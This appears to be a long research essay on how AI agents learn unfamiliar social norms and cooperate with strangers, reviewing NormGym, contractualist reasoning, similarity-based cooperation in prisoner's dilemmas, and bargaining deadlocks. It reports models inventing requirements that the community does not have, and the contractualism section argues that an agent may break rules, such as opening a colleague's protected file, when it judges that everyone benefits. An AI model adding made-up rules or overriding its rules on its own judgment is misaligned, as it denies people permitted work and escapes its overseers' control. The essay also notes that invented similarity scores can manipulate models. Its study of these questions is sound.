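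Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help people see whether their group still enforces its rules. They simulated groups of 100 agents, some of whom punished every violation while others never did. Whenever an important rule applied, one member gained 1 if the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 if not. Ignoring the small loss from signalling a readiness to punish, membership was worthwhile only if more than half of the members were punishers. Members estimated this share from the bystanders they had seen, and left if membership no longer seemed worthwhile.

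Silly rules let members observe more bystanders with almost nothing at stake. If 90% of interactions fell under silly rules, a member saw ten bystanders for every one on whom its payoff depended. In one test, 60% of members were punishers, but everyone had become unsure of this. About three quarters of the groups with 90% silly rules survived to the end, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilising. In another test, only 40% were punishers, so members were better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

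Both results hold only if silly rules place little burden on members. When members already knew roughly how many punishers there were, the rules were a burden with no benefit. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error, and finds that silly rules help them learn both to enforce norms and to comply with them.

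A newcomer that understands this distinction can make better guesses, because important rules should differ between societies only for a reason, while silly rules can differ arbitrarily. If following every rule becomes too hard, the newcomer should compromise on the silly ones first.

### Learning a hidden norm by watching

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can learn a norm they could not have known in advance. It uses 50 invented, arbitrary norms in four families.

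| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue must zigzag away from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Each social group must sit in its own area |

The model being tested had to run errands in a simulated café, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The other agents mostly followed the norm, but at least one did not. Any agent that broke it got a red X that everyone could see. For 200 steps, the model watched, acted and wrote down its current belief about the norm. The researchers then froze its final belief and tested it in new episodes, some in the same café and some in another place such as a bank or library. In each episode, the shortest route broke the norm. To succeed, the model had to finish its errands without breaking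 it.

| | Success in the café | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The errands were easy, and GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm once told what it was. Its main difficulty was finding out what the norms were. What the two best models learned carried over well to new places. The human figure covers 25 of the norms and counts only the best performer on each, so it shows that people can solve these tasks but not how well a typical person would do.

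The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but changed its mind only after it was sanctioned itself. People said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally.

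Part of this gap may come from the set-up. The prompt described the model's own sanctions in words, while a sanction on someone else appeared as a mark in the picture. The model's memory also held little beyond the last ten steps, which makes it hard to notice that something has never been penalized.

Learning only from one's own mistakes is a serious weakness in a one-off encounter, where the first mistake may end the interaction. Training has not yet fixed this weakness. Li and colleagues trained a small model on some norms and tested it on others from the same families. Its success rate rose from 0% to at most 13.7%, but it still almost never revised its beliefs after watching others.

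The stronger models also invented rules. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were requirements that the community did not have. For instance, it correctly described one of the queueing norms but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid.

Real communities would be harder in some ways, since their norms change and their sanctions can be late or ambiguous. But most real norms are less arbitrary than these, and a newcomer can usually ask someone.

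### Copying more than the rule

A newcomer also has to distinguish norms from habits. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) studied this with a small community of language models that debate difficult exam questions. The community had a hidden norm, such as including a particular symbol or replacing "because" with an invented word. The others answered only "No response" to a newcomer's message unless it followed the norm. When it did, they shared their reasoning, which helped the newcomer answer more questions correctly.

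Giving the newcomer a memory of the last ten debates was not enough, even when a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, did the work. The researchers then added a separate component, which they call a normative module, to edit the newcomer's messages before it sent them. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to resemble those of community members.
- Infer + Edit first writes down what the norm seems to be, then applies it.
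- Contrastive compares messages that the community accepted with messages that it ignored.
- Theory of Mind keeps track of what each member seems to believe about the norm.

All four could help, but the results varied greatly with the norm and with the model that ran the module. Direct Edit did best, with messages following the norm about 61% of the time on average. Norms that required adding a symbol were the easiest, and those that required using a word an exact number of times were among the hardest.

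The researchers next gave individual community members their own harmless habits that nobody enforced. The modules copied these too. The modules that followed the norm most reliably also copied the most habits, and many modules copied habits more often than they followed the norm. One module inferred that every message needed a second symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" in addition to the required symbol.

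Copying everything can be sensible when copying has no downside and exclusion is harmful, so Wynn and colleagues gave copying a downside. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave community members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the modules mostly kept copying, and their accuracy and norm-following both fell sharply. With the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, both fell by more than half.

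Direct Edit and Infer + Edit were not given data on which messages the community had ignored, so they had little basis for telling a norm from a habit. The two designs that used this information copied somewhat less. More capable models may also be better at telling the two apart. Li and colleagues gave every agent in their café an irrelevant habit and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had previously followed perfectly. It still scored 100% on six of them and never mistook the habit for the norm. The failure that Wynn and colleagues found may therefore not last as models improve.

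### When there is no rule to observe

Sometimes a newcomer can't learn the rules by watching. The situation may be new to everyone, or the encounter may end before anyone sanctions anything. An agent that can never contact the other society, as with the norms Bostrom attributes to advanced civilisations, has no behaviour to observe. It can still try to work out what the parties would agree to.

This is the idea behind contractualism, a family of theories in moral and political philosophy. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defends a version in which an agreement must leave each party better off than no agreement would, and nobody may obtain it by deception or coercion. The ideal agreement is the one that fully informed, rational people would reach with unlimited time to negotiate. Nobody has unlimited time, so the paper suggests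 several quicker methods.

Bringing the people together to bargain takes the most effort. An agent could instead simulate the bargain by modelling what each party wants. It could also ask what would happen if everyone felt free to act in a certain way, a method called universalisation. A Kantian agent asks a similar question, but here it is a quicker way to estimate what people would agree to. With even less effort, the agent could give each person's welfare a weight fixed in advance and choose the action with the best total. Applying a rule or precedent from earlier bargaining takes the least effort.

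An agent should choose the method m that maximises the expected value of

Π Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ).

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method produces, Δuᵢ is party i's gain from it compared with no cooperation, and C measures the resources the method uses. The product of the gains is the quantity the Nash bargaining solution maximises. A careful simulation is worth running only if it increases this product by more than it increases C.

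Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 decisions an AI agent might face, such as whether to open an unreachable colleague's protected file. A common rule gave the right answer in half of the cases, and in the other half everyone affected would benefit if the agent broke the rule. Models told to follow rules did well on the first half but poorly on the second. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly perfect on both but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose a method first fell in between on accuracy and length. However, the researchers set the right answers themselves, using a simulated bargain as the standard, so the experiment shows that models can carry out the method but doesn't show that the method gives morally correct answers.

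### A drifting barge

Suppose an unmanned ship from one society, North, finds a barge drifting at sea. The barge belongs to another society, South, which North has never dealt with, and the ship can't reach the owners. The cargo is worth 100 to them if the ship tows the barge to port, and nothing if the barge sinks. Towing costs the ship 10. The ship knows nothing about South's rules.

North has a rule against touching other people's property. If the ship follows it, the cargo sinks and nobody gains. If the ship gives everyone's welfare equal weight, it should tow the barge, because towing creates a total gain of 90. But the total is the same whatever fee the ship charges, so this method doesn't determine the fee.

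Universalisation narrows the options. If every ship left drifting cargo alone, both societies would lose all of it. If every ship kept what it rescued, owners would be no better off than if the cargo had sunk. If every ship returned the cargo for a fee between 10 and 100, owners and rescuers would both gain, but that still leaves a wide range of possible fees.

To choose one, the ship could use a precedent. If North's courts usually award 30, the ship gains 20 and the owners gain 70, for a product of 1,400. Or it could simulate a bargain. With a fee of f, the product is (f − 10)(100 − f), which is highest when f is 55. Each side then gains 45, for a product of 2,025. By the formula above, the simulation is worth running if it costs less than 625 more than looking up the precedent, measured on the same scale. (All this assumes that the owners will pay when they collect the cargo.)

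The ship could still get it badly wrong. People in South might dislike unrequested favours, as the Au and Gnau do, or prefer another way of dividing the gains. They might also have a rule that outsiders must never touch a boat painted red. The ship couldn't work out a rule like this by reasoning about people's interests, because the rule doesn't serve any particular interest. Working out what people would agree to is therefore a better substitute for important rules than for silly ones.

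The answer also depends on what would happen without an agreement. Suppose the ship could keep the cargo and sell it for 60, which would leave the ship with 50 after towing. If the ship counts this as its alternative, it gains f − 60 from a deal, and the best fee rises to 80. The ship now earns more because it could take something that isn't its own. Levine and colleagues rule out coercion, so they could exclude this threat. But the ship would then need to know who has a right to the cargo, and the two societies may disagree about that.

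### Unjust norms and conflicting norms

Punishment can sustain almost any rule, including a cruel one. Several of NormGym's norms assign seats or doors by social group. They are harmless in a simulated café, but racial segregation had the same form, and an agent that fully learned its rules would also get a perfect score. The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute mentions that American law did not always require businesses to serve customers of all races. A newcomer that arrived before the law changed and learned only what people punished would have learned to turn some customers away because of their race.

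One answer is that a wider legal order can limit local norms. In the essay's example, the American constitution allows a religious group to shun members who dress immodestly but not to physically abuse children. This helps when the wider order is just, but a society's highest laws may be unjust too.

Contractualism offers another check, since the people a rule harms would be unlikely to agree to it. A newcomer could follow harmless silly rules without asking for a justification, and apply this test to any rule that seriously hurts someone. If the rule fails, the newcomer could at least refuse to help enforce it. This policy seems reasonable, but it makes the newcomer a judge of a society it barely knows. The newcomer may not understand what a practice means to the people involved, and may find it convenient to conclude that they would agree with its judgment.

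Norms can also conflict without either being unjust, as when the two driving agents described earlier pulled over to opposite sides of the road. A visitor can usually follow the rules of the place it is in, but that doesn't help two agents who meet on neutral ground, or an agent whose decision affects people in both societies. On Hadfield's account, a stable order needs one classification that everyone shares. The kind of treaty court described earlier could provide one for two societies, but two agents in a single encounter can't wait for that.

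### Newcomers that change the norms

Learning a society's norms is different when the newcomers are powerful or numerous, because their presence can change those norms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would happen if many AI agents, such as self-driving cars, joined a human group and ignored its silly rules. People might lose some of the evidence they use to judge whether others still enforce the important rules.

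Newcomers who obey every rule could still cause trouble if they never punish anyone. If 21 of them join a group like those in the simulations, with 60 punishers among 100 members, the share of punishers falls to 60 out of 121, just under half. Under the model's assumptions, belonging to the group is then no longer worthwhile. This is one reason to want AI agents to help enforce norms as well as follow them. But agents that enforced every norm they learned would also enforce unjust ones, and they might make arbitrary customs more rigid than people intended.

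AI could also slow down changes that a society needs. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose values adapt to changing conditions while personal AI assistants pull them back towards what they used to value. If conditions change at a steady rate, a person's values lag behind by

(α + λ)/(λw) steps,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the person, and w is how quickly the person adapts. With the paper's default settings (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant has no influence. If the assistant updated five times as fast, the lag would be only 24 steps.

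These figures come from a simple model of one person and one assistant, and nobody has measured the effect in a real society. The model also assumes that assistants hold people to their old values, but in practice they might introduce new ones. Still, an agent that learns a community's norms once and acts on them for years could have a similar effect. To avoid this, it would need to keep checking whether the norms have changed.

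## Does an AI system's own choice tell it what a stranger will do?

Suppose two AI agents play the helping game with no contract, no mediator and no record that anyone will see. According to the first view, both will refuse, so somebody has to change the rules to make helping worthwhile. According to the third view, they may help anyway, if each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. This disagreement is partly philosophical, because causal decision theorists reject that use of evidence. It also depends on whether AI systems' choices are in fact linked and whether the systems act on such a link.

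The answers can differ. Two copies of a model that always refuses to help are exactly alike, but being alike never leads them to help. Another model might help a stranger because it wrongly believes they are alike, and lose 1. The kind of cooperation in the third view requires both a real link between the agents and agents that respond to it.

### How closely AI systems' choices are linked

There are good reasons to expect a link between an AI system's own choice and a stranger's. Many agents run on the same few models because users tend to pick one of the most capable. Different companies also train their models on overlapping data. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, by Akash Kundu, Emanuel Tewolde and their colleagues, cites studies in which models from different companies made similar mistakes, produced similar creative work and were vulnerable to the same attacks.

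Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, had 276 pairs of language models interact in eight games. Pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more, though their work was less novel. The result held after the researchers controlled for other factors, such as differences in how well the two models performed. This suggests that similar models work together better, but the reason may be that they understand each other more easily, which would help them cooperate even if neither drew any conclusion about the other from its own choice.

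Kundu and colleagues compared five models' answers to 150 questions from each of four existing tests. The answers were at least 62% similar on moral dilemmas, personality questions and decision theory, but much less similar on a very hard exam of expert knowledge. These figures don't establish that one model's choice is evidence of another's, because two agents can agree most of the time even if their choices are unrelated.

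An AI system's choice may not help predict even what an exact copy of it will do. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and each copy makes its own random draws. Suppose copies of a certain model help 70% of the time. Someone who knows this learns nothing about one copy's choice from another's, since each has a 70% chance of helping whatever the other does.

A copy that doesn't know how often its model helps can learn about that rate from its own choice. Suppose it thinks the rate is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. If it helps, the higher rate becomes more probable, and it should expect its partner to help with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it refuses, that probability is 0.18. The gap of 0.64 is well above the 1/3 needed to make helping worthwhile.

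For an evidential reasoner, the more a model already knows about models like itself, the less evidence its own choice gives about what another model will do. Publishing experiments on the subject could weaken that evidence further, because later models may learn the results in training. A functional decision theorist would worry less about this, because the copies share whatever process produces the 70%. On that theory, each copy should ask what rate would be best for all of them.

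To measure the link between two systems' choices, researchers could give pairs of systems many one-off problems in which neither system always makes the same choice. One system would predict the other's choice before making its own. The link would be real if taking the predicting system's own choice into account made the prediction more accurate. It would be strong enough to justify helping if the change in the odds was larger than the threshold for helping. High agreement on a questionnaire can't replace this test.

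### Telling models how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues mostly studied whether models respond to similarity, by telling them how similar their partner was. Nine models each played a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to maximise their own points. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. This is the helping game with a benefit of 2 instead of 3, and with 1 added to every payoff, so an evidential reasoner should cooperate when the gap is above 1/2.

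The researchers told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X going from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They defined this as how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also told the model that each agent was independently maximising its own points and that both could see the figure. They had first tried "you are X% similar to your opponent", but the models interpreted this in at least three different ways. They collected ten answers from each model at each similarity level.

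| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From none to full, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From none to full, more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From none to full |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Highest at 80% similarity, where it cooperated 70% of the time, then falling to none |
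| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any level |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time, which matches what Tewolde and colleagues found in CoopEval.

Some models were doing more than reacting to the word "similar". When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit from 2 to 5 and 10, the evidential threshold fell from 50% to 20% and 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating at much lower similarity, reaching almost full cooperation at between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and this had no real effect on the models' choices. Gemini also came closer to the theory when it reasoned for longer, and at its highest reasoning setting it switched abruptly to cooperation at about 50% similarity.

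### The models' reasons

The researchers had another language model check the players' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Each player's own payoff was important at every level of similarity, while the players' combined payoff hardly ever came up. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. So the models seem to have cooperated mainly because they expected to gain by it, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always show why it made its choice.

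Most of the models that used the percentage in a calculation treated it as the chance that their partner would make the same choice, and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. At 40% similarity, for example, Qwen calculated that cooperating was worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and defecting was worth 1, so it defected. Under these assumptions, cooperating is worth more than defecting only when similarity is above 50%.

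A few answers assumed instead that a partner who didn't make the same choice would make the opposite one. In one run at 80%, Claude Haiku calculated the value of cooperating as 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the value of defecting as 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the percentage is read as the chance that both choices match, cooperating has the higher expected value only above 75%. This may help explain why full cooperation often didn't appear until well above 50%.

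GPT-5.4 mini drew the opposite conclusion from the same information. Told that its partner was 100% similar, it reasoned that defecting gave a higher payoff whatever the partner did, so two players who reason alike would both defect. Claude Haiku also argued this way at 100%, and in some runs at 80%, which may be why it cooperated far less at the highest similarity levels. If a model has already decided that defecting is rational, a more similar partner is more likely to defect too. A causal decision theorist would accept this reasoning.

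Claude Haiku's pattern also depended on the prompt's wording. Its cooperation rose steadily with the similarity score when the prompt named a test as the source of the score. When the prompt described how different the agents were instead of how similar, Claude Haiku always defected. With this second wording, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Gemini changed very little.

The models had more trouble with three players. Each player could put 1 point into a pool that grew by half and was then split equally. Gemini contributed at high rates once similarity reached 60%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku never contributed at all. The incentives don't explain this drop, because the threshold under the similarity formula is 50% here too.

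The models may have focused too much on the case where everyone contributes. If each partner has a 50% chance of following a player's decision to contribute, both will follow only a quarter of the time. But contributing is still as good as holding back on average, because the player gains half a point if both follow, loses half a point if neither does, and comes out even if only one does.

Similarity had a different effect in games where the players' interests conflict less. In the stag hunt, the models mostly hunted stag without being given a similarity score, and a low score made some of them less likely to do so. Kundu and colleagues also tested chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and crash if neither swerves. Gemma never swerved when it was told that its partner was 0% similar. One rationale the researchers found was that a completely different driver wouldn't make the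 same choice, so going straight was safe. This reasoning assumes that "0% similar" means "does the opposite", but it could equally mean that the two choices are unrelated.

### Similarity scores that contain no information

The third view gives an agent a reason to help only if similarity is informative about the choice it faces. To test whether models check this, Kundu and colleagues told them where the similarity score came from. One source was the prisoner's dilemma itself, which should be very informative. Another was a questionnaire about everyday interests, such as how much one would like to drive a bus. Two more were lists of die rolls and coin tosses that an outside process had randomly assigned to each agent, which are unrelated to how either agent decides.

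The source made little difference, although the prompt encouraged the models to consider it. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that the random lists were uninformative. When the lists matched 100%, one still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other about 67%. In a separate test, Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated after being told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. People can make a similar mistake. The paper mentions a 2004 experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

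This result weakens the case that current models cooperate for good superrational reasons. Several do the third view's arithmetic quite well, but they use almost any number they are given. Tewolde calls such cooperation "poorly grounded". The experiment may exaggerate the problem, since putting a similarity score in a model's instructions suggests that the model should use it.

Models also overestimated similarity when they had to judge it themselves. Kundu and colleagues showed each of five models another model's answers and reasoning, but not its own answers, and asked it to rate how similar the two models were. The ratings were high even for the expert exam, where the models often gave different answers. Ratings were lower when the models saw the answers without the reasoning, so they may have mistaken a familiar style of explanation for a similar way of deciding.

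The researchers then had the five models play the prisoner's dilemma with these scores. In the table, 1 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 2 is the average if everyone cooperates.

| Test behind the score | Payoff when the score came from comparing answers | Payoff when the models rated each other |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
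| Expert exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The highest average, 1.80, came from ratings based only on explanations of personality answers. That is 80% of the possible gain, about the same as the gain from contracts in CoopEval, although CoopEval used different models and this experiment covered only one game.

Overestimating similarity raised the group's payoff on the expert exam because several of the models made the same mistake, but it is still a risky way to cooperate. GPT-5.4 mini defected regardless of the similarity score, so a partner that cooperated with it got nothing. Only 15 of the 36 possible pairs of the original nine models contain two models that fully cooperate when told they are 100% similar. Anyone who can invent a similarity score could also manipulate models that rely on such scores.

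### Agents that work out the similarity themselves

Meulemans and colleagues found stable cooperation among foundation-model agents, while recent models in CoopEval defected in single rounds. These results may not conflict, because the two sets of agents had different information and chose their actions differently.

CoopEval's models saw only the rules and payoffs in those rounds, so they had no particular reason to think their partner was like them. Comparing the later experiments with their own, Kundu and colleagues explain that Meulemans's agents could see records of play before their final decision. Some had the full history of their play with the partner. Others could compare how they and the partner had each played against the same third parties. An agent that sees it has acted like its partner can infer that they may keep making the same choices.

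Meulemans's agents also planned, considering the consequences of each action before choosing one. Like the embedded agents described earlier, they may treat their own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose. If so, they can behave like evidential decision theorists without being taught the theory.

Records alone are probably not enough. The models in CoopEval also saw their partners' histories under the reputation mechanism, but they recovered only about a quarter to a third of what they could have gained by cooperating. Planning might explain the difference, but so might the choice of models or the contents of the records.

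A history of direct dealings also makes the results harder to interpret, since agents may cooperate to repay past help or to avoid retaliation. The agents that saw only how their partner had treated third parties were closer to the situation of meeting a stranger, but even they knew much more about their partner than an agent does in most one-off encounters. Without any record, an agent has to rely on its initial belief about how similar strangers are to itself.

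### Copies that know they are copies

An agent that knows its partner runs the same model doesn't need a record or a score. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing copies of themselves, and told each copy to maximise its own reward. The copies played single rounds of various games with two to ten actions and could not communicate. The researchers kept changing the order of the action labels so that copies with a habit of picking the first option wouldn't appear to be coordinating.

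A score of 0 meant the copies did as well as they would in the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, where both follow the same strategy. The best joint result scored 1 and the worst scored −1. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including the prisoner's dilemma. The remaining models were much smaller (1 to 14 billion parameters), and most scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma.

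The results for Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna suggest that knowing about the shared identity helped, because recent models nearly always defect in this game when they know nothing about their partner. But the study compared its models with the Nash equilibrium rather than with the same models playing an unidentified partner, so it doesn't show how much the information helped. The smaller models' scores are harder to interpret, since a weak model may cooperate because it has misunderstood the game.

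Being alike helps when copies have to make the same choice, but it can hurt when they have to make different ones. Suppose two copies must each choose one of two doors, and each earns 1 only if they choose different doors. If both reason that the left door is the natural choice, they go left and earn nothing. They would do better if each tossed a coin, because they would then choose different doors half the time.

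Several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 in games like this, close to the worst possible result. Some also did very badly in a game where the players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different option. The two larger models mostly stayed above the Nash score. It is unclear how, since Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number or other signal to break the tie. Without one, identical copies in the two-door game can't reliably do better than tossing coins.

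Larger groups did worse. In games with four to six copies on two teams, most of the smaller models scored below the Nash equilibrium when they had three actions to choose from. The researchers left out Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna because of cost, so it is unclear whether stronger models have this problem.

A shared identity may matter mainly because it suggests shared reasoning. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, who told agents whether their partner would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on this information rather than on whether the partner was the same model. The third view recommends deciding on this basis, since copies of a model may decide differently if their instructions differ, and unrelated models may reason alike.

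### Which decision theory models favour

Another approach is to ask models about decision theory directly, as Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2025) did in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take only a closed box, or also take an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would leave the open one behind. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that it contains the $1 million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is inside. A prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself has the same structure, with the copy's choice in place of the closed box's contents.

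Some of the dataset's questions test whether a model understands the theories, for instance by asking what causal decision theory recommends in a particular case. Others ask for the model's own views on questions that experts disagree about. Models that did better on the first kind tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

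The trend doesn't show that better reasoning leads to the evidential view. More capable models may, for example, have learned more from writing by people who favour it. The dataset also can't easily distinguish evidential from functional decision theory, because the two give the same answer to almost all of its questions. They can give different answers about partners that are only partly similar.

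Emery Cooper, one of the dataset's authors, looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't always give the evidential answer. Sixteen of them partly tested something else. In one, an AI assistant notices that a user's program will make an agent behave more like a causal decision theorist than an evidential one, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the causal answer, but someone who favours evidential decision theory could easily say the same. Evidential and functional decision theory agree on 13 of the other 17 questions, so most of the model's departures from the evidential answer were not signs that it preferred functional decision theory.

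Better reasoning could reduce cooperation with unknown partners and increase it with similar ones. Even an evidential reasoner defects when its partner's choice seems unrelated to its own, and in a plain prisoner's dilemma it has no reason to think the choices are related. A trend towards evidential attitudes can therefore be consistent with evidence that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less, which Tewolde cites from a 2025 study of social dilemmas by Li and Shirado.

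The models in these experiments are not the strongest of late 2026. Kundu and colleagues chose theirs partly to limit expense, and both GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaved so differently from the others, are small models. According to Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, that model is better at mathematical and scientific reasoning than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. If the trend continues, models like Opus 5 and Fable 5 should be more inclined to cooperate with agents they believe are similar to them, and they may also be better at spotting a meaningless score. But a model can favour evidential decision theory when answering questions and still not act on it when helping requires a real sacrifice.

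To find out whether strong models do act on it, researchers would have to stop giving them a similarity score. They could instead give agents genuine evidence about an unfamiliar partner, in a realistic task where helping requires a sacrifice. They would also need to vary the partner's similarity to the agent separately from its general willingness to help. An agent that reasons as the third view recommends would help a sufficiently similar partner even if that partner usually refuses, and would refuse an unrelated partner that usually helps. An agent that only helps those who usually help would do the opposite in both cases.

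## Can strangers settle on the same terms without being exploited?

Two agents that both want to cooperate can still end up with nothing. Suppose A and B can work together in two ways. In one, A gains 8 and B gains 2, and in the other, A gains 4 and B gains 3. If they hold out for different arrangements, both get 0.

The two agents choose by different principles. A wants to maximize the product of the two gains, as in the Nash bargaining solution, which Treutlein recommends for ECL. The products are 16 and 12, so A insists on the first arrangement, with gains of 8 and 2. B wants to maximize the smaller gain, which is 2 in the first arrangement and 3 in the second, so B insists on the second, with gains of 4 and 3. Because they don't agree, they both get nothing.

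The agents can deadlock like this without being selfish. Each principle currently favours the agent that holds it, but if they swapped principles, A would hold out for 4 and 3 and B for 8 and 2. Each would then insist on the arrangement that is better for the other, and they would still get nothing. Tossing a coin between the two arrangements would give them 6 and 2.5 on average, but neither principle recommends this, because the product would be 15 rather than 16 and the smaller gain 2.5 rather than 3.

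Thinking about what the other agent will do doesn't necessarily help either. If A thinks B is equally likely to ask for each arrangement, A expects 4 from asking for the first and 2 from asking for the second. If B is equally unsure about A, B expects 1 from the first and 1.5 from the second. So A asks for the first, B asks for the second, and they clash.

The methods described so far mostly don't address this problem. A contract can enforce either arrangement, but the agents must first agree on which one. Programs that read each other can make their cooperation conditional on either arrangement.

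### Different equilibria and different beliefs

A and B face an equilibrium selection problem, because either arrangement would be stable if both expected it. Clifton warns that agents that select equilibria without coordinating may reach an outcome that is bad for both, as in the game of chicken when the drivers crash because each expected the other to swerve. Two developers could each train a group of agents to treat each other fairly, and the two groups could still learn different kinds of fairness.

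Repeated play doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose two agents, A and B, meet repeatedly, and one of them has to give way each time. A gets 5 when B gives way and loses 1.5 when A does. B gets 2 when A gives way and loses 1 when B does. If they take turns, A averages 1.75 and B averages 0.5. For both to average about 0.9, A has to give way twelve times for every seven times B does. Both arrangements seem fair, and an agent that expects one will think an agent following the other is cheating.

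Agents can also clash because they start with different beliefs, or priors. This prior selection problem is especially dangerous when one agent threatens another. Suppose A demands 60 from B and threatens to destroy something that B values at 100. A would lose 20 by carrying out the threat. B can't tell whether A has committed to doing so, and should give in only if it thinks the chance that A has is above 60%.

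A thinks the public evidence makes that chance 70% and assumes B agrees, so it expects B to pay and binds itself to carrying out the threat. But B puts the chance at 50% and refuses, so A loses 20 and B loses 100. They would have avoided this destruction if they had shared either estimate. At 50%, A would have foreseen the refusal and not made the threat. At 70%, B would have paid, though it would still have been blackmailed.

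One objection is that designers who know their agents will meet could agree in advance on one equilibrium and one set of beliefs. If they can coordinate that closely, they could build a single agent to act for both sides, and the problem would disappear.

The reply is that designers may be able to coordinate on some things but not everything. Two companies that would never share an agent might still agree on a bargaining procedure for the most serious disputes, or on a method for turning shared evidence into a probability. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs wouldn't work, because the target of a threat would gain by claiming not to believe it. This reply is fairly convincing for a few large AI companies that know about one another, but it doesn't help agents whose makers have never been in contact.

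Agents could also try to agree on what game they are playing when they meet. In his *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah summarises a proposal by Clifton in which agents first talk until they share a model of their situation, then play an equilibrium of that model. Each agent has a reason to misdescribe the situation in its own favour, so each walks away if the other's description differs too much from its own. But two honest agents with very different beliefs would also walk away.

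Even a long record of someone's behaviour may not reveal what they will accept in a one-off encounter. Shah gives an example based on the ultimatum game described earlier, with $10 to split. Over many rounds, a responder refuses every offer below $4. It may be building a reputation, in which case it should accept $1 in a final round. Or it may have committed itself to refusing such offers even then. Both explanations fit the record, however long it is. A proposer that wrongly assumes the first and offers $1 gets nothing.

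### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

If agents can't agree on what is fair, each needs a policy for offers it considers unfair. Suppose two agents are splitting $10, and the responder thinks $5 each is fair but the proposer offers it $1. A responder known to accept such offers will get $1 from everyone. One that always refuses doesn't encourage them, but it gets nothing from a proposer who honestly disagrees about fairness.

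In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a policy between these two. An agent can accept less than its fair share as long as the other side also gets less than it would have from a fair deal. In his example, the agents get 8 each if they don't cooperate, and one of them considers 12 each fair. That agent should refuse 9 for itself and 14 for the other, because accepting would reward the other for demanding more. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other, because both do better than 8 and the other gains nothing by asking for more than 12.

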